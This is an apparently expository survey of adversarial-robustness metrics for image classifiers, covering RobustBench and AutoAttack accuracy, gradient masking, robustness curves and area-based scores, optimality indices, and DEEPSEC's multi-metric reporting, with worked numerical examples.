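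In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks had an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a large network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, at 44.04%. The best score in 2021 was 66.56%, and the newest entries date from 2024. CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten, is much harder. The top entry on its RobustBench leaderboard has an adversarial accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

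A single score doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses on ordinary images in exchange for robustness. The leaderboards list clean accuracy, but they don't show what a similar network would have achieved without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made that comparison for the 186 defended networks on four of the leaderboards. On average, the defended networks' clean accuracy was lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a related design by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two of the networks he could match were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

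### A strong classifier or a failed attack

The main objection to accuracy under attack is that a score can be high either because few adversarial examples exist within the budget or because the attack didn't find them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack gives users no way to tell which is true.

Gradient masking is the best-understood way for an attack to fail. Large scores alone can cause one form of it. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the class with 5 is correct. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities of the two wrong classes, which are large enough here to give the attack a usable gradient.

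Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answer for any possible image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which the 32-bit numbers in common use can't represent. The computer rounds them to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to move in.

The DLR loss avoids this problem. For an image the network still classifies correctly, its simplest form is minus the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400, also −0.5, so rescaling the scores has no effect.

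Croce and Hein found this form of masking in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy only reduced its accuracy to 79.67%, which would have made it the most robust network of its time by a wide margin. They found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. After they divided the network's scores by a constant, ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 41.16% without rescaling, and the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

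Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built automatic checks for such problems in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). Each of their six indicators detects one way a gradient-based attack can fail and points to a remedy. One detects missing or zero gradients. The network just described had this fault, and the remedy was a different loss. Another indicator detects attacks that stop while the loss is still improving, and a third detects attacks that pass through a successful adversarial example but return a later point that the classifier gets right.

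These diagnostics help to judge the attack, but they can't replace the accuracy figure. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss and the steadiness of the gradient's direction were similar across adversarially trained networks whose adversarial accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better.

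Masking can also come from gradients that are present but misleading. In a "k-winners-take-all" network, each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts what happens a step away. One such network had a published adversarial accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. FAB found no adversarial examples, and the best gradient-based attack left accuracy at 32.34%, while Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.44%.

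An attacker who ignores the gradients should not do better than one who uses them, so this result was a sign that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. The warning can only detect failures that a random search exposes.

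The current leaderboards include more cases in which AutoAttack was too weak. Four entries add a component to another network on the list. Three use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values around their average, and one uses a neural ODE block.

| Added component and original network | Original network, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
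|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, top CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, fourth-placed CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, top CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, top CIFAR-10 network of 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each of the four components appears to help by between 1 and 5 points under AutoAttack alone, but these gains vanish under stronger attacks. Against MeanSparse, the evaluators ran the network normally but replaced the troublesome component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Against the neural ODE block, they created adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them. The results show that a defence can appear to improve robustness under AutoAttack when it doesn't, even on networks the benchmark accepts. They don't prove that the components do harm, because the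 original networks did not all face equally thorough attacks. Ranking by the AutoAttack column, as Bunzel does, puts a MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10, whereas RobustBench's own ranking puts it second.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 2025 finding that even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings.

### How attack settings affect the score

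Maho and colleagues object more generally that an attack is a function of the original image, the classifier and the attack's settings. Success rate and average distortion depend on all three, so neither can measure the classifier alone. PGD, for example, rarely succeeds with a small budget, while with a large one it nearly always succeeds but produces large distortions. Comparisons can also be misleading when networks use different input scales. A change of 0.03 is 3% of the range for inputs from 0 to 1, but only 1.5% for inputs from −1 to 1.

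Their solution is a "best effort" mode, which searches for the attack settings that give the smallest successful perturbation on each image. In their test on one ImageNet classifier, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a faster attack called BP all reached the same result when given enough computation. This suggests that a thorough search can make the result depend much less on the choice of attack, although it takes a lot of computation.

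AutoAttack instead uses identical settings for every classifier. This makes results reproducible and prevents researchers from choosing settings that favour their own defence. But identical settings do not make the test equally hard for every classifier, because they may find perturbations close to the true minimum size on one network and much larger than the minimum on another.

### Measuring how close an attack comes to the best available

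AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, puts a number on this shortfall. It runs a pool of attacks on the same classifier and keeps, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found. These perturbations give a robustness curve, which plots adversarial accuracy against the budget, and a stronger attack gives a lower curve. The Attack Optimality Index compares the curve of a single attack with that of the whole pool. In the form that Scionis and colleagues give, it is

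AOI = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the pool's curve)

where R is clean accuracy multiplied by the smallest budget at which the pool reduces accuracy to zero. Both areas run from zero to that budget. The index is therefore the area the attack removes as a share of the area the whole pool removes, and a value of 100% means that the attack matches the pool at every budget.

Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and two attacks find the following perturbations, in units of 1/255.

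| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area under the curve | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4.00 | 80% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 60% |
| Best of A and B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.75 | 100% |

The pool breaks every image by a budget of 5, so R is 1 × 5 = 5. Because the classifier gets all four images right before any attack, the area under each curve is the average perturbation, with anything above 5 counted as 5. For attack A, the index is (5 − 4)/(5 − 3.75) = 80%.

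Adding a third attack that finds perturbations of 1, 3, 5 and 3 lowers the area under the pool's curve to 3, and attack A's index falls to (5 − 4)/(5 − 3) = 50%, although attack A has not changed. The index measures how far an attack is from the best result so far, which may be far from the true minimum. If a classifier masks its gradients and every attack in the pool relies on gradients, an attack can score close to 100% while missing most of the adversarial examples.

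Scionis and colleagues computed the index for AutoAttack on 30 defended networks. AutoAttack normally tests only one budget, so they ran it at about ten budgets per network and filled in the curve between them. The index ranged from 98.3% to 99.9% under ℓ∞, the distance AutoAttack's main leaderboards use. Under ℓ2 it ranged from 93.7% to almost 100%, with the lowest values on ImageNet networks. Their own combination of minimum-norm attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack under ℓ∞ on 10 of 13 networks held back for testing, and under ℓ2 on 12 of 13.

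The ℓ∞ result is reassuring for supporters of AutoAttack because a pool of newer attacks improved on it only slightly for most networks. But the index averages over many budgets and images, so it does not bound the error at 8/255 for any one classifier. A gap of one or two points in the index is also hard to dismiss when the top two entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard differ by 0.61 points of accuracy.

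### What one score establishes

The leading CIFAR-10 score of 73.71% means that the network misclassifies at least 26.29% of the test images when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. This includes the roughly 6.3% of test images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Anyone can verify the errors without trusting AutoAttack by running the network on the altered images. For the other 73.71%, we know only that the attacks failed, so the score is an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under attacks of this size.

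Occasionally a proof shows how tight the bound is. One network on RobustBench's list, trained so that a verifier could prove its robustness, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so AutoAttack's score is at most 0.4 points too high. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and a network designed to be easy to verify may also be easy to attack thoroughly.

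Comparing two classifiers by their upper bounds is less reliable than using either bound alone. If one classifier scores 74% and another 72%, their true accuracies could be 70% and 71%, reversing the order. The comparison is sound only if the attack overstates both accuracies by about the same amount, or if the gap is too large to be explained by a difference in overstatement. The current leader's 30-point lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues is therefore much safer evidence of greater robustness than its lead over the runner-up.

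Even a perfect attack at 8/255 would measure accuracy at only one perturbation size, and classifiers can rank differently at other sizes. An ℓ∞ score also doesn't show how well a classifier would withstand an attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls perturbations of 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spotted nearly all of the altered images. That matters to anyone who runs a detector alongside the classifier, but it doesn't invalidate the bound. AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detection, since the threat model limits only the size of the changes, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both it and the classifier.

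## The case for measuring how large a perturbation is needed

Accuracy at a fixed budget doesn't show how narrowly the classifier got each image right or wrong. Many researchers therefore treat robustness as a distance and measure how much an attacker has to alter an input before the classifier misclassifies it.

The simplest such measure is the average minimum perturbation, which McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* as one of the original definitions of adversarial robustness. It requires no choice of budget, and the distances being averaged also give adversarial accuracy at every budget. Accuracy at 8/255, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on accuracy at 4/255.

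### Adversarial frequency and severity

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) made an early attempt to turn these distances into standard metrics. They objected that researchers were training networks on adversarial examples from one algorithm and then testing them with the same algorithm. A network could pass such a test by learning to resist only that algorithm. They wanted measures defined without reference to any algorithm.

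They started from pointwise robustness, ρ(f, x), which is the smallest ℓ∞ distance at which classifier f changes its answer for input x. If f gets x right, this is the minimum perturbation. If f gets x wrong, the minimum perturbation is zero, but ρ is the distance to the nearest point where f gives some other answer. They then defined two statistics for a threshold ε:

adversarial frequency: φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

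adversarial severity: μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

Frequency is the share of inputs whose predicted label can change within the threshold, which is the prediction change rate under a perfect attack. Severity is the average distance for those inputs only. The name is confusing because a smaller value means a more severe problem. Bastani and colleagues leave out inputs beyond the threshold because, in their view, it doesn't matter how robust an input is once it is robust enough.

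In the earlier example, counting only the inputs that each model initially classifies correctly, frequency at a threshold of 8 equals the attack success rate, and severity equals the average distortion of the successful attacks. Model B looks better than model A on both measures.

Bastani and colleagues considered frequency more important than severity, and suggested using severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. The survey by Wang and colleagues repeats this advice, which is sensible because severity, like any average over successful attacks, can fall when a defence protects an input near the threshold. This may explain one of the 2016 results. Training an MNIST network further on adversarial examples reduced its frequency from 7.15% to 5.03%, a clear improvement, but its severity also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7 (on the 0 to 255 scale), which counts as slightly worse.

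Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018) raised two other problems in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*. To save computation, the 2016 search looked only for changes to the network's second most probable label, so it could miss the nearest adversarial example if that example had a different label. Severity is also useless with a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by exactly ε, because every distance then equals the threshold.

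The term "adversarial severity" has since changed meaning. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses it for the expected minimum distance over all inputs, with no threshold. This is the same as the average minimum perturbation, and it can rank two classifiers differently from the 2016 statistic.

### From a distance to a curve

An average can hide large differences between inputs, so some researchers prefer to show the whole distribution. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed this in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. They plotted the error rate against the budget, which gives a rising line. Most later work plots adversarial accuracy, which falls:

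a(ε) = (number of test inputs with r(x) > ε) / N

The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. Since attacks find only upper bounds on r(x), a measured curve lies on or above the true one. Göpfert and colleagues also defined a "margin curve", which counts inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It starts at zero, and its value at any ε is the adversarial frequency.

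A curve removes the need to pick a budget, but it still requires a choice of distance measure. Göpfert and colleagues examined how much this choice matters, beginning with linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum w·x + b and choose a class by its sign. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by a constant. Under ℓ2 the constant is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and under ℓ∞ it is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Changing the distance measure therefore only stretches or squeezes the curve for a given linear classifier.

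Changing the norm can still reverse the ranking of two linear classifiers, because it rescales each classifier's robustness curve by a different factor. Suppose one classifier uses a single pixel and another gives equal weight to two pixels. If every input is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 from the first boundary and 1.2 from the second, the second classifier looks more robust. Under ℓ∞, the distances are 1.0 and 0.85, so the first looks more robust.

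When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of norm can change even the shape of the error curve. Göpfert and colleagues built a classifier with a parabolic boundary and placed every input at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The ℓ2 error curve jumps from zero to 100% at a budget of 1, while the ℓ∞ curve climbs in steps. They concluded that an evaluation should begin by stating which kind of perturbation the classifier has to withstand.

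Dong and colleagues added a second curve, which plots accuracy against the strength of the attack, measured in iterations or queries. Suppose an attack reduces two defences to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. Their worst-case accuracy is the same, but Dong and colleagues regard the second as more resistant. That difference matters if the attacker pays for each query or risks detection. It matters much less if the attacker has a copy of the network, because running another 90 iterations then takes little computation, and a defence that merely masks its gradients could score well on this curve. The second curve also helps to check the first, since accuracy that is still falling at the last iteration suggests that the attack stopped too early.

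### What a single threshold can hide

Dong and colleagues found that the relative robustness of two defences could change with either the perturbation budget or the number of attack iterations. Risse and colleagues (2020) criticised the use of a single budget most directly, in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They found that 12 of the 22 papers they examined had used only one. When they tested CIFAR-10 classifiers at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the order of the classifiers changed, so a paper that reported only one of these budgets would have given a correct figure but a ranking that didn't hold at the others.

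They also proved that two classifiers can swap order at any budgets one chooses. This is possible because the only constraint on a curve is that it can't rise as the budget grows. At four successive budgets, one classifier could score 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% and another 80%, 80%, 60% and 60%. The lead changes at every step, though neither curve rises. Testing at a few budgets therefore can't guarantee that the order is the same in between.

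A defence can also overfit to a threshold. If every paper reports accuracy at 8/255, researchers have a reason to train for perturbations of that size, even if accuracy collapses at slightly larger ones.

Models A and B show how much a single budget can conceal. The perturbations are again in units of 1/255.

| Budget | Adversarial accuracy of A | Adversarial accuracy of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
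| 2.5 | 80% | 70% | A |
| 5.5 | 50% | 60% | B |
| 8 | 40% | 40% | Neither |
| 10.5 | 20% | 0% | A |

Models A and B appear equally robust at the usual perturbation budget of 8, but they differ in how large a perturbation each input needs. A has some very fragile inputs and some very robust ones, while B's inputs need perturbations of more similar size. An attacker limited to perturbations of 5.5 would cause more errors in A, and one allowed 10.5 would make B misclassify every input.

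Risse and colleagues concede that a curve takes much more computation than a single point, and that when two curves cross, someone still has to judge which perturbation sizes matter.

### The area under the curve is an average distance

The obvious way to reduce a curve to one number is to take the area under it. This area equals the average minimum perturbation, where inputs the classifier already gets wrong count as zero.

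To see why, take one input with minimum perturbation r. The classifier gets it right at every budget below r and wrong from r onwards, so its own "curve" is a step with a height of 1 and a width of r. The area under that step is r. The curve for the whole test set is the average of N such steps, and the area under an average of steps is the average of their areas:

∫ a(ε) dε = (r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(x_N)) / N, with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

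Initial errors add no area but still count towards N.

Model A's curve is at 90% up to a budget of 2, at 80% from 2 to 3, and so on down to 10% between 11 and 12. The strips under it have areas of 1.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 6.2. The strips for model B have areas of 2.1, 1.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 5.4. Both totals match the averages calculated earlier.

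The average over initially correct inputs, which favoured B by 7.7 to 6.9, is this area divided by clean accuracy (5.4/0.7 and 6.2/0.9).

### Scores that summarise the curve

Several later scores are variations on this area that differ in which part they include and what the vertical axis measures.

**Accuracy-robustness area.** Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) introduced this score in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. It is the area between a classifier's curve and the flat line of a naive classifier that ignores the image, which on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time. If accuracy falls in a roughly straight line, the area is about

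½ × S × (A − N),

where A is clean accuracy, N is the naive accuracy and S is the perturbation size at which the classifier does no better than the naive one. They measured size by the root-mean-square change, which is the ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values in the image.

One paper compared its own CIFAR-10 network with one from Mądry's group. The paper's network had a lower clean accuracy, 68.4% against 90.9%, but it kept some predictive power up to a perturbation size of about 0.07, against 0.03 for the other network. The area under its curve of accuracy against perturbation size was also larger, at 0.0197 against 0.0124. The two curves crossed at a perturbation size of about 0.013.

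**Expected viable performance.** McCoppin and colleagues, most of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argue that a classifier below some minimum accuracy is useless, so differences below that level shouldn't count. A machine that sorts post by reading handwriting, for instance, might save money only if its error rate stays at or below 5%. They call the minimum accuracy the viability threshold, τ, and define

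EVP(τ) = ∫ a(δ) dδ, with δ running from 0 to D,

where D is the perturbation size at which accuracy first falls below τ. Unlike the accuracy-robustness area, this includes the full height of the curve down to zero, but it stops at D.

With τ at 80%, model A scores 2.6 and model B scores zero, because B's clean accuracy is below that threshold. With τ at 60%, both score 3.9, and with τ at 40%, A leads by 5.6 to 5.2. Among real CIFAR-10 networks, the best network depended on the threshold. An ordinarily trained network came first for thresholds above about 95%, and a network trained against small perturbations came first between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, a network trained against successively larger perturbations came first.

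The owner of a system might at least know the threshold. For those who don't, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default based on the number of classes, which is 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. Hardly anyone would call a classifier with 1.7% accuracy viable, so on ImageNet the default includes almost the whole curve and loses most of the idea's benefit.

**Adversarial hypervolume**, from *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024), replaces accuracy with the network's confidence in the true class. For each image, Guo and colleagues divide the range of budgets up to a limit into ten equal intervals, and at each budget they search for the perturbation that most reduces this confidence. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against budget, averaged over the images. In one version, confidence is (log m + log p) / log m, where m is the number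 of classes and p is the probability the network gives to the true class, with negative values set to zero. With ten classes, a probability of 100% scores 1, 50% scores 0.70, and 10% or less scores zero.

Hypervolume can separate networks that have the same accuracy, but it can also rank networks differently than accuracy does. In Guo, Gong and colleagues' ℓ∞ results, one CIFAR-10 network had an adversarial accuracy of 72.35% and a hypervolume of 0.702, while another had 60.27% and 0.750. They suggest that the more accurate network may simply be less confident, and that low confidence may even be a sign of robustness. If so, a higher hypervolume doesn't always mean a more robust network.

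Part of the problem is that a misclassified image can still add to the score. If the true class has a probability of 40% and a wrong class has 50%, the image scores 0.60. A second version of the metric avoids this by using the gap between the true class and the strongest wrong class, but the two networks stay in the same order, at 0.429 and 0.508. Neither version separates confidence from robustness. As in the earlier softmax example, multiplying a network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer on any image, but it pushes the confidence of correct answers towards 100% and so can raise the hypervolume.

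**Defense Optimality Index.** The newest score, from Scionis and colleagues, compares each classifier with the best results in a pool. They run the same combination of minimum-norm attacks, E, on every classifier in a pool M. For each image they take the largest of the distances found:

d*(x) = max over f in M of d_E(x; f)

These distances describe an imaginary classifier, the "defense frontier", that is as hard to fool on each image as the hardest classifier in the pool. The index is

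DOI(f) = (area under f's curve) / (area under the frontier's curve).

Both areas cover budgets from zero to the one at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. A classifier scores 1 only if its curve matches the frontier everywhere. The index applies to defences, and its counterpart for attacks is the Attack Optimality Index, which compares an attack with the best in a pool.

Suppose a pool contains only A and B, and the inputs have the same order of fragility for both. The larger distance for each input is then 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12, with an average of 6.4. A scores 6.2/6.4, or 97%, and B scores 5.4/6.4, or 84%. A falls short of 100% because B is harder to fool on two of the inputs.

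### Which budgets the area counts

Every summary of a curve gives some weight to each budget. The plain area weights them all equally, which is hard to justify if no realistic attacker would use some of them. A leads B by 0.8 in area, and half of that lead comes from budgets above 8. If A's most robust input needed a perturbation of 22 instead of 12, A's area would rise from 6.2 to 7.2, but its accuracy at every budget below 12 would be unchanged. If an attacker's budget were equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 8, B would be more robust, with an average accuracy of 52.5% against 47.5% for A.

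The networks that Woods and colleagues compared show the same problem with real data. RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 equals a root-mean-square change of about 0.009. The curves cross at 0.013, so the network with the smaller area is more accurate at the leaderboard's budget. In defence of their metric, Woods and colleagues say that a change of 0.013 is generally invisible, which makes somewhat larger budgets relevant too. But their network's area extends to 0.07, nearly eight times the leaderboard's budget. McCoppin and colleagues warn that gains at very low accuracy are more likely to be illusory, because perturbations that large may change what the image shows.

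Supporters of curves can reply that a fixed budget is a weighting too, and a more extreme one, since it puts all the weight on a single size. The formula from which McCoppin and colleagues start makes the weights explicit:

R = ∫ f(δ) p(δ) dδ

Here f(δ) is how well the system works under perturbations of size δ, and p(δ) is how likely that size is. Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 is the special case in which the attacker always uses 8/255. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on knowing p. McCoppin and colleagues treat all sizes as equally likely when they have no better information.

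The upper limit of integration can matter as much as the weights. Any minimum perturbation above the limit is counted as the limit itself. Of the two classifiers from the start, one has a minimum perturbation of 0.035 on all four images, and the other has 0.01, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.10. With a limit of 0.05, the areas are 0.035 and 0.0325, so the first classifier leads. With a limit of 0.06, they are 0.035 and 0.0375, so the second leads. The hypervolume has this weakness because its users choose the limit. Guo, Gong and colleagues used limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2 in their experiments.

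Expected viable performance and the Defense Optimality Index don't need an upper limit on the perturbation budget to be set by hand. The first stops where the classifier stops being viable, and the second where the frontier reaches zero. This prevents anyone from picking a limit that favours one classifier, but it doesn't make the range of budgets more relevant. For the Defense Optimality Index, the single most robust image in the whole pool determines where the range ends.

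### Scores that depend on a pool

A classifier's relative score can change when the pool of models changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Adding a third model that needs a perturbation of 20 on every input raises the frontier's average from 6.4 to 20, which lowers A's index from 97% to 31% and B's from 84% to 27%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and have published a fixed reference pool so that later defences can be compared against the same frontier.

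The objection is weaker for rankings than for scores. The area under each classifier's curve is its average distance, and the index divides this area by the same number for every classifier in the pool. Adding or removing a defence therefore rescales all the scores together and can't change the order of the remaining classifiers, provided that the attacks and test images stay the same. The index ranks classifiers exactly as average distance does when initial errors count as zero, so any objection to ranking by average distance applies equally to the index. The division shows how far each classifier is from the best results so far.

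Changing the attacks is more serious because a new attack may find much smaller perturbations on one classifier than on another. This changes the numerators by different amounts and can reverse the classifiers' ranking.

### When the distances are too large

Minimum-norm attacks fail too, and experiments by Bastani and colleagues showed how badly in 2016. On their MNIST network, an older search method found an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, while their own search found 7.15% at the same threshold. After they trained the network further on examples from the older method, the frequency fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with that method, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with their own. The network had mostly learned to resist the search used to train it, which was the problem they had originally complained about. Defining robustness without mentioning an algorithm therefore doesn't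 help much if an algorithm has to estimate it.

Their own search also overestimated distances. A ReLU network is linear within a small region around each input, and they searched only that region, where the nearest input with a different label is quick to find. A closer adversarial example could lie outside it.

Attacks that overestimate the minimum perturbation affect average distance more often than accuracy at a fixed budget. The average is too high if the attack misses the minimum on any input, while accuracy is wrong only when an input's true distance is within the budget and the attack's estimate is beyond it. For example, if an input's true minimum perturbation is 9 and the attack finds 12, the average is too high but accuracy at a budget of 8 is still correct.

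Scionis and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the smallest distance that any of several attacks finds. But these attacks all rely on gradients, and the researchers say their method can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain parts without usable gradients. They note that the method could also include gradient-free attacks, since it requires only a distance for each image.

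Curves can also be used to reject a classifier without computing an area or choosing a perturbation budget. Extra queries can only lower a measured curve, so if a test with few queries already puts a new classifier's curve below an established one's at every perturbation size, further testing of the new classifier can't raise it. In one ℓ∞ comparison on CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries per image were enough to reject a candidate against a classifier tested with 12,000. The established classifier's curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack on it could still close the gap. But because the two measured curves never cross, no choice of weights or limits for an area would change which classifier ranks higher on these measurements.

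## The case for reporting many metrics together

Accuracy at a fixed budget and distance to the nearest error both measure how easily an attacker can cause an error, but not how serious the error is or how much effort it took. Suppose two content filters each misclassify half of the altered images in a test, but the first is typically 99% confident in its wrong answers and the second 55%. An operator who sends every answer below 60% confidence to a human reviewer would catch most of the second filter's errors and almost none of the first's, at least until attackers learned about the reviewer and aimed for higher confidence.

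Attacks can also vary widely in running time. When Silva and colleagues attacked a network intrusion detector using 1,000 records, one attack changed 89.2% of the predictions in 0.17 seconds, while another took seven minutes to change 9.4%. A defence can also affect how the classifier handles ordinary inputs, and a person may or may not notice inputs altered by an attack. Some researchers therefore want many metrics reported together.

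### DEEPSEC's fifteen metrics

DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues presented in 2019, was an early attempt to report many metrics together. It included 16 attacks and 13 defences, with ten metrics for attacks and five for defences.

| What the metrics measure | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Attacks: errors and confidence | Misclassification rate; average confidence in the wrong class; average confidence in the true class |
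| Attacks: visibility | Average distortion; structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images; perturbation sensitivity distance, which gives more weight to changes in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily |
| Attacks: durability of the adversarial examples | Noise tolerance, the gap in probability between the wrong class and its nearest rival; success after blurring; success after image compression |
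| Attacks: cost | Computing time per adversarial example |
| Defences: side effects | Change in clean accuracy; share of inputs the defence corrects; share it spoils; change in confidence; change in the full set of class probabilities |

The five defence metrics compare the defended classifier with the original on unaltered inputs, so they don't measure protection. DEEPSEC measured protection by the defended classifier's accuracy on adversarial examples.

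The side-effect metrics can detect changes that clean accuracy misses. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 88%. It may have broken 3% of the classifier's predictions and fixed 1%, or broken 10% and fixed 8%. In the second case, 18% of predictions have changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which matters to anyone who has built other software around the old classifier's behaviour.

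### Guo and colleagues' longer list

Guo and colleagues kept all of DEEPSEC's metrics except computing time and the two for blurring and compression. They added metrics for ordinary image corruption, how thorough the test is, and the inside of the network. They give the total as 23, but they define 24, or 25 if you count the shares of corrected and spoiled inputs separately.

| Family | Metrics |
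|---|---|
| Coverage of the network by the test images | Three neuron coverage metrics |
| Visibility | Average distortion; structural similarity; perturbation sensitivity distance |
| Accuracy and confidence | Clean accuracy; adversarial accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks; confidence in the wrong class and in the true class; noise tolerance |
| Ordinary corruption, such as snow or blur | Average error rate; the same rate minus the clean error rate; how often the label flips between successive frames of increasing noise |
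| Side effects of a defence | DEEPSEC's five defence metrics |
| Distance to the decision boundary | Empirical boundary distance, in two versions |
| Stability inside the network | Noise insensitivity; neuron sensitivity; neuron uncertainty |

The coverage metrics borrow an idea from software testing, where a good test should exercise most of the program. The simplest one takes the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training images, divides it into k equal sections and counts how many of these the test images reach:

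coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

Guo and colleagues use 100 sections per neuron. If a network had only two neurons and the test images reached 90 sections of one and 50 of the other, coverage would be 140/200, or 70%. This metric measures how thorough the test images are, and a low value means they left much of the network's behaviour untested. The other two coverage metrics count neurons whose outputs fall outside the training range. Guo and colleagues read a high value on these as a sign that the model can't handle unexpected inputs well, rather than as a sign of a thorough test.

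Empirical boundary distance starts at each image and moves in a set of random directions until the label changes:

EBD = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n) / n

Here dᵢ is the shortest distance found from image i to the decision boundary. An attacker would rarely choose a random direction. If the boundary were flat, the shortest of 1,000 random paths to it from a CIFAR-10 image would typically be more than ten times as long as the minimum perturbation. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend this metric for measuring robustness to random noise.

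Noise insensitivity compares the loss L on an image x with the loss on altered versions μ:

I(ε) = average of |L(x, y) − L(μ, y)| / ‖x − μ‖∞, with ‖x − μ‖∞ ≤ ε

A lower value means a more stable network. The altered versions can come from attacks, random noise or blurring, so the average may look good even if a few alterations do great damage.

Guo and colleagues advise choosing metrics by purpose. They recommend the five side-effect metrics for comparing defences, and neuron sensitivity and neuron uncertainty for redesigning a network. Neuron sensitivity measures how much a neuron's output changes between an image and its adversarial version, so it can show which layer amplifies the perturbation. They also recommend testing with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, white-box and black-box attacks, and ordinary corruption. They don't say how to combine the results, so a buyer who finds one classifier ahead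 on 12 metrics and behind on 11 still has to decide which metrics matter most.

### How DEEPSEC's averages misled

DEEPSEC's summary tables averaged each defence's results over the attacks. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) called the platform's goals laudable but its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading".

Nicholas Carlini argued that security should be measured by the worst case, not an average. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC gave the highest "average security" to NAT, a weak form of adversarial training. Earlier work had found that NAT was less accurate than the method of Mądry and colleagues when researchers attacked each defence directly.

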